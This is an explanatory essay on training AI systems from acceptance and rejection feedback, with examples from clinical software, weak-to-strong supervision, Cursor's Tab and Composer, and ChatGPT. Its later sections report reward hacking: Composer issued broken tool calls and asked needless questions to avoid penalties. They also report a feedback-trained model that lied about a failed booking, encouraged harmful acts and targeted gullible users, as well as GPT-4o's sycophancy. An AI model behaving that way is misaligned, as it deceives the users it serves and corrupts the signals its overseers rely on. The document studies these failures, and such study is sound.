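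Negotiation is harder to study this way. The radiologists gave one probability for each condition, so they could move towards the AI's estimate or away from it, but they couldn't accept part of a recommendation and reject the rest. A clinician who takes the recommended fluids and refuses the vasopressor may be giving the two parts of the advice very different weights, in which case an average weight of 0.26 would describe neither part.

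### What laboratory cases leave out

Participants in these experiments may try less hard because no patient will suffer from a mistake, or reject advice more freely because nobody will sue them. The first concern is fairly small for the radiologists, since Agarwal and colleagues found that those in the study were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. The second is more serious, because the experiment removed the penalties and rewards that follow a decision at work. The lie-detection study probably understates the reluctance to accuse, since no participant had to face the writer.

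Laboratory experts also have only the extra information that researchers give them. The radiologists had a written clinical history, but they couldn't examine the patients or see earlier X-rays, because there were none. The 4% gain from the history therefore probably underestimates how much experts benefit from information that a model lacks, and more of their rejections could be justified in practice than in the experiment. The fact-checkers had even less of an advantage, because although they could search the web, few would have known much about the subject of a random statement.

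The experiments were also short. A doctor who uses the same system for years may learn which of its warnings to trust. About 60% of the radiologists had used some AI tool before, but not necessarily this one. Long use could reduce neglect, or it could make people careless, as the recruiters became. Doctors may not learn much from experience alone, because they seldom find out whether a rejected recommendation was right. The fact-checkers found out within seconds every time, and they still remained overconfident over 30 statements. Agarwal and colleagues say it would take different experiments or longer studies to find out whether longer training would help.

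## Training rules that weigh rejections unequally

Some logged rejections come from experts who noticed something the model missed, and others from experts who gave its advice too little weight. The basic preference method counts all rejections equally. Four proposed rules each weight them by a different factor: how competent the expert is, whether other experts would have done the same, when the expert stepped in, or how confident the model already was. Only the competence rule comes from work on rejected medical advice. The others come from child welfare, robotics and the training of language models, so a clinic would have to adapt them.

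### Weighing by competence

Singh and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences and add a number $k$, between 0 and 1, for a clinician's capability in one field, such as heart failure drugs. If the software recommends $r$ for a patient in condition $s$, the probability that the clinician prefers a different action $a'$ is

$$P(a' \succ r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(k)\,[R(s,a',c)-R(s,r,c)]}}, \qquad \beta(k) = b_0 + b_1 k$$

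Here $R$ is the reward model's score, and $c$ is the workplace and its payment contract. Every clinician gets at least the weight $b_0$, and capability can add as much as $b_1$. A low $\beta$ makes the clinician's choices more random. If one option scores two points higher, she prefers it 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, but 65% when it is 0.3. Training also multiplies each response by $\beta$, so a capable clinician's rejection changes the scores more.

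With $c$ included, the same treatment for the same patient can score differently under two payment contracts. Singh and colleagues intend this, because they think the right action depends partly on economics. A hospital might reasonably object that the payer shouldn't affect which treatment its software ranks highest.

The weights are meant to prevent suppression bias, in which refusals by unskilled clinicians eliminate a good recommendation. In the example of 50 clinicians, 35 have a capability of about 0.2 and refuse to start the SGLT2 inhibitor. Suppose the other 15 have a capability of 0.9 and accept it, the patients are alike, and $b_1$ is 1. If $\beta$ only multiplies each response, the fitted probability that the drug is the better choice is the accepting clinicians' share of the total weight.

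| Weighting | Each refusal | Each acceptance | Total against the drug | Total for the drug | Fitted probability that the drug is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 1 | 1 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| $b_0 = 0.1$ | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 15 | 59% |
| $b_0 = 0.325$ | 0.525 | 1.225 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 50% |
| $b_0 = 0.5$ | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24.5 | 21 | 46% |

With $b_0$ at 0.1, the rule leads the software to prefer the drug over referral. At 0.5, the software still learns to prefer referral, even with perfect information about who is competent. The result depends only on the ratio of $b_0$ to $b_1$, which in this example must stay below about a third for the rule to work. Singh and colleagues don't give a value for either number, so the remedy isn't fully specified.

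The rule can fail if a larger majority refuses. A capability of 0.9 is only 4.5 times as large as 0.2, so if 41 of the 50 clinicians refused, the rule would drop the drug for any positive $b_0$. The likelihood ratios calculated earlier suggest that the gap in weights should be much wider. On a logarithmic scale, where independent evidence adds, a careful expert's acceptance counts about 15 times as much as a habitual refuser's refusal.

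Singh and colleagues also describe a clinic where experienced internists refuse the drug in 15% of cases and early-career nurse practitioners refuse it in 80%. They attribute the difference to capability and conclude from the internists' figure that the recommendation is right about 85% of the time. In doing so, they assume that every refusal by an internist is correct. The careful expert from the earlier calculations also rejects 15% of recommendations, but three in five of her rejections are mistaken.

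### Measuring competence with the model being trained

Applying the weights requires an estimate of each clinician's capability. Singh and colleagues get it by alternating between two steps, much as the Dawid-Skene method does. First they hold the reward model fixed and rate each clinician by how well the model predicts her responses. Then they hold the ratings fixed and refit the reward model with the new weights. They suggest updating the ratings weekly and the reward model monthly.

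The method needs clinicians who differ in skill. If they were all equally capable, the software couldn't separate a bad recommendation from a good one that nobody felt able to carry out.

The procedure is also circular, because capability means agreement with a model that learned from the clinicians it rated as capable. As a result, the same responses can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the initial ratings. Suppose that after each round the software gives a capability of 0.9 to everyone who agrees with its current preference and 0.2 to everyone else, with $b_0$ at 0.1. If all 50 clinicians start with equal weight, referral leads by 35 to 15. The 35 who refused are then rated 0.9, and referral leads by 35 to 4.5 in every later round. If the software instead starts with accurate ratings, the drug leads by 15 to 10.5, the 15 who accepted keep their high ratings, and the drug stays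 ahead.

A working system would rate clinicians on many recommendations in the same field, which would help if the majority were wrong about only one drug. Singh and colleagues also propose basing the first capability ratings on credentials, experience and specialty. But they would count all rejections equally for the first four to eight weeks, and a reward model fitted to data from those weeks could initially learn the majority's error.

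Agreement with a reward model is a doubtful measure of a clinician's competence. A reward model that scores the software's current advice highly will predict Clinician C's responses almost perfectly, because C accepts nearly all of that advice. It will be less accurate for an experienced doctor who often acts on information that isn't in the data, and that extra information could cause her to be rated below C.

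To avoid this circularity, Singh and colleagues check the finished reward model against patient outcomes, which they keep out of training so that the check is independent. If the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, they discard the model and train a new one, giving more weight to the initial capability ratings.

This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on knowing what caused each outcome. A patient who went to hospital after a referral might have gone there anyway. Singh and colleagues say developers will need statistical methods for separating cause from coincidence, but don't propose any. Patients also change insurers or get treatment elsewhere, and billing records often don't show a slow decline. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not which ratings or rejections caused the problem.

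If the most capable clinicians share a mistaken habit, Singh and colleagues expect the model to learn it faster with these weights than with equal ones. They call this amplification bias and recommend comparing the model's advice with guidelines and with practice at other sites.

Singh and colleagues, whose company runs such a platform, do not report testing whether the weights improve recommendations. The argument that counting all rejections equally can suppress good advice is mathematically convincing, but whether their rule prevents this in a clinic is still unknown.

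### When a withdrawn recommendation can't recover

Suppose the check on outcomes fails and the software stops recommending the SGLT2 inhibitor. Clinicians can then no longer accept or reject it on the screen, so the log gets no new evidence that could reveal the mistake. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem.

Their example describes the opposite case, in which an organization trains its clinicians to refer fewer patients to cardiologists, and the clinicians reject the software's suggestions to refer. The software learns to suggest fewer referrals. A few patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but the records show only that their heart failure worsened, not that the software had stopped suggesting a referral. The rejection rate falls, the capability ratings stabilize and the reward model's outputs match the clinicians' decisions, so anyone watching those three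 measures would think the system was improving.

Singh and colleagues propose keeping a list of recommendations that the software has stopped making, comparing it with guidelines, and occasionally showing a low-scoring recommendation again. This won't help much if the same 35 clinicians see it, because they will probably refuse it for the same reason. The developer would learn more by showing it to clinicians who can carry it out and tracking their patients' outcomes.

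The clinic could also address the reason for the refusals. For Clinician B, Singh and colleagues would have the software show the patient's kidney function and potassium, state that both are in the safe range, and add a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. If B then prescribes the drug, the log will contain an acceptance, which reweighting his old refusals could not have produced. His next refusal would also be better evidence, because lack of confidence would be a less likely cause.

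### Learning where experts agree

Rating individuals is unnecessary if the developer can find cases that nearly all experts would decide in the same way. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* trains on the experts' decision in those cases and on the recorded outcome in the rest:

$$\text{training label} = \begin{cases} \text{expert's decision} & \text{if experts would agree} \\ \text{recorded outcome} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

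Usually only one expert has seen each case, so the method estimates agreement indirectly. It first trains a model to predict the expert's decision from the facts on record. If the model gives one decision a probability above 95%, and its probabilities are accurate, experts very likely agree about cases of that kind.

If a single doctor sees nearly all the patients from one clinic, the model may be predicting only that doctor's habits. The method therefore calculates, for each expert, how much a prediction would change if that expert's past cases counted slightly more. It keeps a case if many experts influence the prediction and nearly all push it in the same direction, or if no single expert makes a noticeable difference.

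The rule can fill some of the gaps left by selective labels. If hotline staff never investigate a certain kind of call, no outcomes exist for it, and a model trained on outcomes has to extrapolate from other calls. The staff's unanimous decision not to investigate offers some evidence about these calls.

The method mostly excludes expert decisions that depend on private information. If a doctor's choice depends on how the patient looks, nobody can predict it from the chart with 95% confidence, so the method uses the outcome instead. This stops the model from copying decisions that its inputs can't explain, but it also means the model learns little from rejections based on information it lacked.

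The study tested the rule on emergency-room records with 20 simulated experts. A model trained on outcomes learned to predict who would need a hospital bed. In the simulation, patients over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority, and the experts knew this. The table gives the probability that each model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

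| How the simulated experts behave | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random for younger patients without pain who will need a bed | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Wrongly turn away 72% of those patients | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half of the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
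| All experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the second row, the rule extracts useful knowledge from experts whose decisions, taken together, are worse than chance as a training source. These experts are wrong about one group 72% of the time, which isn't consistent enough to pass the 95% test, so the rule leaves those mistakes out of the training data but includes the experts' sound judgements about older patients and pain.

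The same threshold explains the collapse in the last row. When all the experts turn away every woman, their decisions pass the test and replace outcomes that would have contradicted them. Ordinary weighting lets in a shared bias gradually as it becomes more common, but this rule can exclude a bias that affects 80% of decisions and still let in one that affects nearly all of them.

You can't tell from the decisions alone whether unanimous experts are right. The study suggests measuring the gap between how often the model gives priority to men and to women, before and after adding the experts' decisions. This gap shifted by 59 percentage points when the method failed, but it also shifted by 10 to 21 points in simulations where accuracy held up or improved. A large shift is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias.

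A test on real data used 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline from before the county introduced its risk tool. The usual training target is whether the county later removes the child from the home, which misses children who need help but can stay with their families. Adding the staff's consistent decisions made the model better at finding cases in which an investigator later confirmed the allegation or the county offered services. The model still predicted removals better than one trained only on staff decisions. However, confirmed allegations and offers of services are partly human judgements made within the same child-welfare system, so they might reflect the same assumptions as the hotline staff's decisions.

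The hotline staff made their decisions without seeing an algorithm's recommendation. In a log of responses to advice, staff can also agree with one another because of automation bias or because an alert annoys them all. Staff in one Vanderbilt psychiatric department nearly always dismissed the suicide-risk warning described earlier. A model trained with a consistency rule could learn those dismissals as expert knowledge, and checking for the influence of one person wouldn't prevent this, because the whole department tended to dismiss the warning.

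People can also agree because they followed the same bad instructions. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who trained people to classify television violence and pushed so hard for agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Low agreement isn't a defect when experts legitimately differ in their values. Under the consistency rule, though, low agreement is a reason to use the recorded outcome, so whoever chose that outcome settles the dispute.

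### Using the moment of intervention

Spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to intervene, but a car that copied him would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting into that position. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore trained robots on when the expert intervened and ignored how good the corrections were.

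The robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step, and the method needs no other definition of success. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to maximize its total reward, which means avoiding both the interrupted action and earlier actions that tend to lead to an interruption.

It does need people to intervene for the right reason. In the simulations, the expert compares the robot's action with the one she would take. If hers is better by more than some margin, she intervenes with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise about 5%. In the terms used earlier, $s$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.05, so an intervention has a likelihood ratio of 19, compared with 6 for the careful expert's rejection.

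Luo and colleagues compared this with interventions at random times and with HG-DAgger, a standard method that trains the robot to copy the expert's corrections. A score of 100 means performance equal to that of a very good reference controller.

| Simulated task | Expert's own score | Learning from well-timed interventions | Learning from random interventions | Copying corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
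| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Even an expert who could barely do a task could teach it if she recognized bad actions. Random interruptions were usually much less effective. They worked well in the walking task when a strong expert took over, probably because the robot also trained on what she did after taking control.

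A mathematical result in the paper explains why poor performers can be good teachers. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best possible behavior, $V_{\text{exp}}$ the value of the expert's own behavior, and $V_{\text{ref}}$ the value of the behavior she uses as her standard when judging the robot. The shortfall of the trained robot is at most

$$\min(V^*-V_{\text{ref}},\; V^*-V_{\text{exp}}) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

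The second term grows with $\delta$, the margin by which an action has to be worse before she steps in, and with $\epsilon$, how often the robot's actions differ from hers or her standard's. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. For a robot that copies the expert, $V^*-V_{\text{exp}}$ replaces the minimum, so an expert with good judgement but clumsy control limits it more.

A person then used a 3D mouse to supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of practice, about 20 minutes in all, the arm fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time. These are good results for so little feedback, but an operator can see immediately whether a peg is going into a hole, while a doctor often can't tell whether a treatment is working until weeks later.

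Clinician B refuses the drug against his own judgement, so his rejection misleads this method. He might otherwise suit it well, because he also has better judgement than skill. If 35 of 50 clinicians do the same, recommending the drug averages −0.7. If the other 15 would reject a recommendation to refer, referral averages −0.3, so the method learns to recommend referral over the drug, even though it ignores what B did instead.

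Clinician C creates the opposite problem, because she interrupts almost nothing and so reports nearly every recommendation as fine. Advisory software could also get a perfect score by recommending nothing, since there would be nothing to reject. To prevent this, a developer would also have to reward useful recommendations, as the code editor Cursor does with accepted suggestions.

### Letting a confident model discount its supervisor

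A model that knows more than its supervisor might do better by trusting itself when they disagree. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model as the supervisor. They trained it on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, and then calculated the share of the performance gap that weak supervision recovered:

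$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the share of the gap recovered is one half. Burns and colleagues found roughly this share on language tasks when a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, trained GPT-4. The strong model didn't simply copy the supervisor's mistakes. In their view, it had already learned the relevant concepts from its general training, so the labels mostly showed it which task to do.

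They recovered nearly 80% by adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the strong model for holding to its own answers. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the training objective in this form:

$$L = (1-w)\cdot \text{CE}(f, y) + w\cdot \text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

The strong model's prediction is $f$, the supervisor's label is $y$, and $\hat f$ is the model's prediction rounded to a definite answer. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. The weight $w$ starts at 0 and rises during training, so the model learns the task from the labels before its own predictions also become targets.

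Suppose a model gives the drug an 80% chance of being right and the supervisor's label is "refer". Training on this example alone moves the model's probability for the drug towards $w$. If $w$ is 0.6, the probability settles at 60% and the model keeps its answer. If $w$ is 0.2, the probability falls below one half, the rounded answer changes to "refer", and the model then comes to agree with the supervisor completely. In real training, thousands of examples affect the same model at once, so the model can also keep its answer because the supervisor's label doesn't fit the pattern of the others.

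The formula does not test whether the supervisor is right. If a model makes 900 confident recommendations and 95% are right, the other 45 are mistakes. The careful expert rejects 27 of those mistakes, along with about 86 of the confident recommendations that were right. Dismissing all 113 objections would usually be correct, but the model would lose the 27 that could have exposed errors it has no other way to detect, such as the AI Clinician's badly grouped doses.

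The experiment also differs from a clinic, where a doctor who disagrees with a model often has information the model lacks. The weak supervisor had no such information because both models saw the same text.

Burns and colleagues present their methods as proofs of concept because none worked in every setting. Results were especially poor when they trained reward models on ChatGPT preference data, the task of theirs closest to learning from rejections. They also point out that a small model's errors may be hard for a strong model to imitate, whereas future models may represent human behavior well enough to copy human errors easily.

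### What later work says about weak supervisors

The confidence loss looks less dependable in research since 2025 than it did from the 80% figure. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the loss improved performance only slightly in a test with models from the GPT-2 series. That test used a weight of 0.2 to keep training stable. In the single-example calculation above, that weight is too low for the model to keep its own prediction when the label contradicts it.

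More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its theoretical framework, briefly training a strong model on weak labels generally doesn't converge on the right answer. The strong model and the labels have different errors, and no mixture of the two can be relied on to cancel both sets of errors.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies how a simple image-recognition network changes during training. When data were plentiful, the strong network first corrected the supervisor's wrong labels, but training for too long could make it worse again. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes two cases. In one, the stronger model beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. In the other, more labels help, as long as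 the stronger model is large enough. Both papers study much simpler systems than a clinical model, but they give developers reason to test on cases with known answers during training and not to assume that a longer log is better.

Other researchers use only some of the supervisor's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) ignores them on questions that the strong model probably knows how to answer. This risks ignoring the same 27 objections as before, because the model can seem to know an answer when it is confidently wrong.

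Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead estimate whether the supervisor's label is correct. The supervisor is a weak model, and they record whether it gets each of a set of questions with known answers right. They train a small network to predict whether the weak model is right from its internal activity as it answers. For questions without known answers, they keep the labels that the network rates most likely to be correct and train the strong model on those.

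In one comparison on multiple-choice questions, the weak model's accuracy was 43.1% and the strong model's was 73.8% before training on the weak model's labels. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the strong model's accuracy to 74.7%, and training on the labels in which the weak model was most confident raised it to 75.1%. Training on the trusted labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% reached with correct answers. Across eight such comparisons, trusted labels did as well as correct answers in five, better in one and worse in two.

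The advantage was smaller in mathematics. On competition problems, a strong model improved from 18.9% to 26.0% with randomly chosen examples, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with correct answers. The network also became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

A hospital can't read a doctor's internal activity, but it could try to predict which rejections are sound from what it records: the kind of case, the time taken, the stated reason and what the doctor did instead. It would need a sample of rejections that reviewers had judged, such as the 2,448 Boston overrides that pharmacists assessed. The idea is promising but untested on human experts. It could also favor easy cases and might exclude unusual but correct objections, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter tended to select easier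 examples first.

### One correct objection among fifty responses

A specialist might notice that a recommended drug harms a certain kind of patient, while 49 colleagues accept the recommendation out of habit. Using the same numbers as before, the table compares this case with one in which 35 unskilled clinicians reject a good drug.

| What the rule looks at | 35 of 50 refuse a good drug | 1 of 50 refuses a harmful drug |
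|---|---|---|
| Competence | Keeps the drug if $b_0$ is below about a third of $b_1$ | Keeps the drug, because 49 acceptances at 0.3 outweigh one refusal at 1.0 |
| Agreement among experts | Learns from outcomes, because 70% is too little agreement | Treats the 49 acceptances as expert knowledge and ignores their outcomes |
| Moment of intervention | Drops the drug in favor of referral | Keeps the drug, which earns an average of −0.02 |
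| The model's confidence | Keeps the drug if the model is confident in it | Keeps the drug if the model is confident in it |

Under the right conditions, three of the rules can keep the model recommending the good drug, but all three also tend to keep it recommending the harmful one. Under a competence rule, the specialist's rejection could outweigh her colleagues' acceptances only if they were given almost no weight. That would require evidence that they had accepted carelessly, which the log doesn't contain.

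Changing the weight of a rejection doesn't reveal why the specialist objected. A reviewer might find out in a few minutes by reading the chart, and each verdict adds to the sample a hospital would need to predict which other rejections to trust.

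## Products and workplaces that learn from acceptance and rejection

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts and displays a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it, or just keeps typing. The model behind Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company can't investigate every rejection the way a reviewer can read a patient's chart to find out why a specialist objected. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on users' responses. The training method needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

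### When a suggestion is worth showing

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the training with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns an average of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward shows a suggestion only above that threshold. With a reward of $A$ for an acceptance and a penalty of $B$ for a rejection, the threshold is $B/(A+B)$. Rewards of +3 and −1 would also give 25%, while +0.5 and −0.5 would give 50%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

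The reward counts an acceptance three times as much as a rejection only because the designers wanted a 25% threshold, so the weights don't measure how strongly each response bears on whether the code is right. For the careful expert in the earlier calculations, a rejection was stronger evidence than an acceptance, with a likelihood ratio of 6 compared with 2.25. To learn whether the suggested code was right, a developer would need $s$ and $f$, which the reward doesn't include.

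The threshold can also come from the programmer's time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, show that, under certain assumptions, a suggestion wastes time if the chance of acceptance is below

$$p^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting it} - \text{time to edit it after accepting it}}$$

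Suppose that a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check. A programmer who rejects it needs 20 seconds to write the code, while one who accepts it needs 8 seconds to fix it. Accepting saves 12 seconds of work, so the suggestion should be shown only if its chance of acceptance is at least 3/12, or 25%. If checking takes 6 seconds, the threshold rises to 50%. Mozannar and colleagues could not predict these times well from the logs of GitHub Copilot, a similar tool, so their method predicts only whether the programmer will accept.

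Ordinary text is quicker to check than code, so a suggestion can be worth showing at a lower chance of acceptance. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, build a reward from typing speed. They assume that reading a suggested character takes about 8% as long as typing one, and that glancing at the suggestion and back takes about 12% as long. Under these assumptions, a ten-character suggestion, considered on its own, is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above about 9%. They also cite research in which people liked autocomplete even when it slowed them down, so time saved may be the wrong objective.

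### Higher acceptance from fewer suggestions

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher accept rate. They don't give the old rate, but if it was 20%, 1,000 suggestions from the old model would have led to 200 acceptances and 800 rejections. In the same period, the new model would make 790 suggestions, with about 202 acceptances and 588 rejections. The number of acceptances hardly changes whatever the old rate was, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, so almost all of the improvement is that programmers have fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore.

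That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the code got better. A programmer accepts a suggestion before running it, and automation bias can lead her to accept buggy code that looks right. She may also reject correct code because she had something else in mind. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report no data on bugs, tests passed or time saved.

An accept rate can rise while a tool becomes less useful. Mozannar and colleagues tested their filter on logs from 535 Microsoft programmers, who had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. One setting would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Out of 1,000 suggestions, this setting hides 529, including 46 that programmers had accepted. Programmers had accepted 179 of the remaining 471, so the accept rate rises to 38%, but they lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.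 The researchers calculate a rate of 45.6% but expect that to be too high. A more cautious setting hides 253 of the 1,000 suggestions, including about 13 that programmers had accepted.

Many rejections also depend on what the programmer is doing at the time. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. A model given only the code and the suggestion predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 83.6% when it was also given what the programmer was doing. Like the busy doctor's rejections, many of these are weak evidence about the quality of the suggestion.

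Developers might also use the chance of acceptance to choose between suggestions, but this could favor short ones. The first line of a ten-line solution is more likely to be right than all ten lines, so a programmer is more likely to accept it alone. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used an acceptance model to score every possible opening fragment of the remaining solution. When the prompt already included some code, the top-scoring fragment for more than 60 problems fell within the first fifth of the solution. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. Part of this bias could come from the acceptance model's training data, which included only Copilot's own suggestions, and these may already have been short.

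### An agent that avoided negative feedback

Cursor's Composer is a coding agent that takes a programmer's description of a task, then reads files, runs commands and changes the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains this agent on users' reactions, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, the company tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse.

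In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Persistence is a better measure than a click on "accept", because the programmer has had time to notice a fault and remove the edit. But bad code can persist if nobody looks at it again. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because they waited less. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these fairly small changes.

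Cursor also describes two ways in which the model learned to avoid negative feedback. Composer works by issuing tool calls, commands such as "read this file". Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. The model then began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

This can happen without the model planning it. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at 30% of one kind of task. Its valid attempts earn an average of −0.4, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls have no effect on training, so they don't become less likely in this way, and over many rounds they make up a growing share of what the model does on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

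The other way was to ask the user to clarify a risky request. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so a model that asked a question instead couldn't lose reward for bad code. This behavior is harder to correct because clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, and penalizing every question would teach the model to guess. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem when the share of responses with edits fell, and they changed the reward function until the rate stabilized. They don't explain what they changed.

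Both problems involve an action that training doesn't penalize. Tab also gets zero reward for showing nothing, but that makes sense because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. Someone who gives Composer a task has, and a needless question wastes their time. Clinical software could develop a similar problem. If it recommended only "consider a specialist's opinion", few doctors would bother to reject it, and its rejection rate would be misleadingly low.

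Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in simulated tests, because real users are trying to get something done. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". Programmers can run the code, so their approval depends partly on whether it works. Approval is a less reliable sign of a good answer when users can't check the answer or want to hear something harmful.

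### Models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a method designed for single responses marked good or bad, since a product's users seldom compare two answers to the same question. Other language models simulated the users.

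| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage the user |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
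| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the model had information that the tool had failed, but the user couldn't see this, so a good rating couldn't show whether the booking existed. This differs from the clinics described earlier, where the expert usually had private information that the model lacked.

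Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with a mix of simulated users. Even when only 2% of them would give good ratings to harmful advice, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and give them such advice, while it treated everyone else appropriately. Average ratings wouldn't reveal this. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with such users, and would have to notice that the model treated them differently. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

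Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and more often steered users away from booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. As with Composer's questions, training produced a more reasonable-looking way to avoid bad ratings.

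The simulated users were more extreme than most real ones, and in the mixed population their descriptions contained clues that they were gullible or dependent. Williams and colleagues report that the result held when they left out the gullibility, and that larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved harmfully. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products.

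### When user ratings entered ChatGPT's training

A milder problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

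OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update that made its model more sycophantic had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

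A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$, the honest answer scores $0.8 - 0.3w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3w$. The honest answer scores higher when $w$ is below one third. Above that, training favors flattery, even though the main reward still ranks the answers correctly.

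OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which would make it useful for finding errors. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user may press it for a correct answer or for a pleasant one. A developer could, for example, send thumbs-down ratings to reviewers and give thumbs-up ratings little weight in training. Some thumbs-down ratings would still come from people who disliked an honest answer.

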